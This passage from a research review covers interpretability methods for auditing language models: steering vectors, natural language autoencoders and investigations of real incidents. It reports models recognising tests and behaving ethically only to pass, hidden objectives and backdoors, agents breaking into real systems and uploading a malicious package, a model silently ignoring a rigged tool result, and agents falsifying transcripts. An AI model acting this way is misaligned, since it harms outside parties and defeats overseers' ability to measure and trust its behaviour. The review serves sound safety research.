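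These results show less benefit from internal access than did the audits that used activation differences or neuron readings. Those auditors' tools compared the model with its version before fine-tuning, which may explain part of the difference. Audit difficulty also depends on how researchers implant the behaviour. In *AuditBench*, models trained on synthetic documents were easier to audit than models trained on demonstrations, and stronger training against confession made auditing harder.

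### Suppressing test recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Output-based tools can mislead if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes this happening with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests unexpectedly fell to 0 per cent, because it had become much better at recognising the tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass.

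Anthropic's interpretability researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to compute a direction for recognising a test. When they subtracted it from the model's activations and repeated the tests, the model misbehaved about 8 per cent of the time. This showed that the score Anthropic had been about to rely on was wrong. Finding the error by rewriting the tests would have been difficult, because they would have to be realistic enough that a capable model didn't recognise them as tests.

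The model's true rate of misbehaviour could be higher than 8 per cent, because the subtraction only partly suppressed the model's recognition that it was being tested. It could also be lower, because steering can damage a model in ways that look like misalignment. Nanda and colleagues say that ruling out such side effects is a core difficulty of this kind of work.

### Turning activations into text

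A steering vector helps only when the auditor already knows which concept to look for. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, describe an activation without being asked a particular question. An NLA consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study:

- The verbaliser receives an activation $h$ in place of one token of its prompt and writes a description $z$ of up to about 500 tokens.
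- The reconstructor reads only $z$ and produces a vector $\hat h$. It is cut off at the layer that $h$ came from.

Training adjusts both models to reduce the reconstruction error,

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat h(z) \rVert^2.$$

The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient descent. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a smaller error. The NLAs in the study explained 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the activations.

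This loss doesn't require the description to be true, or even readable. In some early runs, the text became garbled while reconstruction improved. The researchers therefore began by training both models on summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 guessed what a model reading a passage would be "thinking about". They also added a penalty to keep the verbaliser's writing from drifting. To check for a hidden code, they paraphrased the descriptions or translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

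#### Results in audits

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave NLAs to AI auditors investigating the model from the 2025 game. Without any training data, the auditors found the hidden objective 12 to 15 per cent of the time, compared with under 3 per cent using other tools. In a typical successful audit, the auditor got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then read NLA descriptions of this as a known bias of reward models. The NLA's training text did not include the Oxford documents, but the NLA started as a copy of the misaligned model, so its weights already contained some knowledge of them.

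The auditors still failed at least 85 per cent of the time, even with help that a real auditor wouldn't have. The researchers read activations from just before the middle of the model because earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias there. The output of an NLA for a later layer mentioned individual biases but never reward models.

NLAs also suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 recognises tests more often than its written reasoning indicates. Anthropic reports signs of this in 16 per cent of cases in a test of destructive actions during coding, and on 26 per cent of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark. The rate was under 1 per cent in ordinary use. When researchers rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic, the rate fell or stayed the same on each.

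These percentages are useful mainly for comparisons. The researchers sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript if the description of any sampled token mentioned a test, so a different number of tokens would give a different rate. On a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, test recognition appeared less often in the NLA's descriptions than in the model's own statements, apparently because few of the sampled tokens came from the relevant passage.

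### Invented explanations

NLA descriptions often contain false statements. One description of a passage about Korean history named a historical source that the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. But they could check only claims about the input text, because there is no transcript of the model's unwritten reasoning to check the other claims against.

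Accurate reconstruction does not guarantee that an NLA's descriptions are true either. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* changed the guesses used at the start of training for NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B. Including some irrelevant statements did little harm. When all the initial statements were implausible, however, the finished NLA reconstructed activations almost as accurately as a normal one, but 99.3 per cent of its own statements were implausible. The NLA's two models can evidently learn to use false statements that identify an activation well enough to reconstruct it. An NLA's descriptions may therefore depend heavily on Claude's initial guesses.

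### From a description to a cause

Even when a description is true, an investigator can't tell from it which part of the activation it came from, which weights produced that part, or whether later layers use it. The verbaliser is itself a large network, and its descriptions could include inferences that go beyond what the activation contains. Researchers need further evidence to find a cause.

Researchers used this approach on an early version of Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. In one transcript, the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt, and the model still answered in Russian after the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in its original language. They searched the training data and found such examples, so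 they could trace the behaviour to the data without needing to locate the weights behind it.

In another case, Opus 4.6 used a tool to do a sum whose answer was 491. Researchers had rigged the tool to return 492, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool. An attribution graph supported this, showing that features for a number ending in 91 were active while the model read the question and that the model later attended more strongly to its own answer than to the tool's.

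Researchers can also test a description by editing it. In one experiment, the system prompt told Opus 4.6 that even numbers earned a reward, and the user asked for an odd number. The model usually gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activations at one token. The model then gave odd numbers more often, and steering with a random vector had less effect. This is evidence that the description captured something the model uses. However, the behaviour is fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Claude's public interface.

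Computing requirements limit all of these methods. Training an NLA for Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 H100 graphics cards. Reading every token becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens, and investigations of AI agents often involve much longer ones.

### Investigations of real incidents

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. According to the prompts, there was no internet access, but the outside company that built the exercises had left it open by mistake. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 outside machines installed it. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described the internet as simulated. Anthropic had at first largely accepted this explanation,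 but it withdrew that judgement in the assessment.

The researchers looked for signs that the model's activations contradicted its words. They used NLAs and the template lens, which measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word. Words of doubt such as "perhaps" scored highly at 11.6 per cent of positions in sentences where the model called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2 per cent in matched sentences. Of 234 actions where the model referred to a simulation, 44 had NLA descriptions indicating that the environment was real. Without a control figure, it is hard to know whether 44 is a high number, because NLA descriptions can contain made-up details.

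NLA descriptions of the model's answers to follow-up questions sometimes mentioned "building a justification for continuing". But the model was writing an argument for continuing at the time, so the NLA may only have summarised the text. The researchers made a more informative comparison using an internal research model involved in a separate incident. They found consistent signs of rationalisation in 10 of 210 answers where it carried on with its task, and none in the answers where it stopped. Anthropic concluded that the internal evidence only "weakly" suggests a mismatch between what the models wrote and what they represented.

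Experiments on behaviour gave clearer results. When separate copies of Mythos 5 saw each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, they judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in its reasoning for about 1 per cent of actions. A line explicitly stating that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route, whereas weaker evidence changed what it wrote but not its actions. The researchers found no single root cause in the training data. They say they trust the model's written reasoning and its answers to follow-up questions most, because they have the most experience interpreting them.

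Other investigators have had no evidence from inside the model. In July 2026, AI agents running a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, points out that the words "activation" and "interpretability" do not appear in METR's 91-page report. METR couldn't query the main model involved, and relied on about 1,300 transcripts and a message board the agents had used. The agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts that METR evaluated. Records of the activations might have helped, but nobody has shown that current methods could have made sense of them.

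### Two teams change course

The interpretability team at Google DeepMind had already decided that most existing methods work poorly on this kind of behaviour, which involves large models, complicated environments and long chains of reasoning. In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues announced that the team had turned from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to what they call pragmatic interpretability. They now choose a task with a measurable result, such as finding a hidden goal, and try the simplest methods first, including prompting, probing and reading the model's written reasoning.

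Their experience with SAEs was a large part of the reason. For much of 2024 the team had used sparsity and reconstruction error to guide improvements to SAEs, but it was unclear what a smaller error would make possible. Practical tests were more informative and mostly disappointing. As in Kantamneni and colleagues' tests, probes built on SAE features mostly did no better than ordinary probes on unfamiliar text, although the team had expected them to. SAEs also did poorly at unlearning. In the Sonnet 4.5 audit, SAEs did no better than the vector from a single pair of prompts.

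Nanda and colleagues still consider SAEs a powerful way to discover things nobody thought to look for, such as features that distinguish people and places a model can recall facts about from those it can't. When researchers know what they want to study, however, they are better off building a dataset for it. The team gave SAE research a lower priority because the benefits didn't seem to justify the resources the field was putting into it.

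Anthropic's team announced a similar change a year later in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), dated 3 December. The team's main aim used to be to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks. It now puts more effort into research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, particularly detecting misalignment that a model doesn't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. It also continues basic research on how models think and generalise.

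Lindsey's reasons have more to do with urgent demand than with disappointment. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so monitors that read the reasoning may miss more. Unwanted behaviour in real systems has also created more work for investigators. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports, for example, that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs during tests by the UK's AI Security Institute.

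### The case for full mechanistic understanding

Nanda and colleagues call reverse-engineering models one bet among several. They don't argue that anyone should stop trying, and they accept that it might succeed with more time and money. They have doubts because obstacles such as SAE reconstruction error and self-repair remain, and because current models' long interactions with tools make their behaviour more complicated.

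Partial methods can't show that a model is free of hidden behaviours, which is a good reason to keep working towards a complete account of its mechanisms. The Sonnet 4.5 audit found misbehaviour that the tests had missed, but it couldn't establish how much remained. A complete account could in principle do so. It would also cover information that a model can't express. For example, a backdoored model may be unable to name its own trigger, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that an NLA might then miss the trigger even if mechanistic methods can detect it.

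Results on practical tasks can also mislead researchers. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that recognises only explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now". It could score perfectly on a benchmark but fail on a model that deceives strategically. Researchers who understood how it worked would be more likely to notice the flaw before relying on the detector.

The 2026 work on neurons and weight decomposition also gives the ambitious programme more to build on than it had when DeepMind's team changed course, although a complete account of a large model is still far away. Pragmatic audits already use the programme's methods. For example, the attribution graph that helped explain why Opus 4.6 ignored the rigged tool came from research into how models compute their answers.
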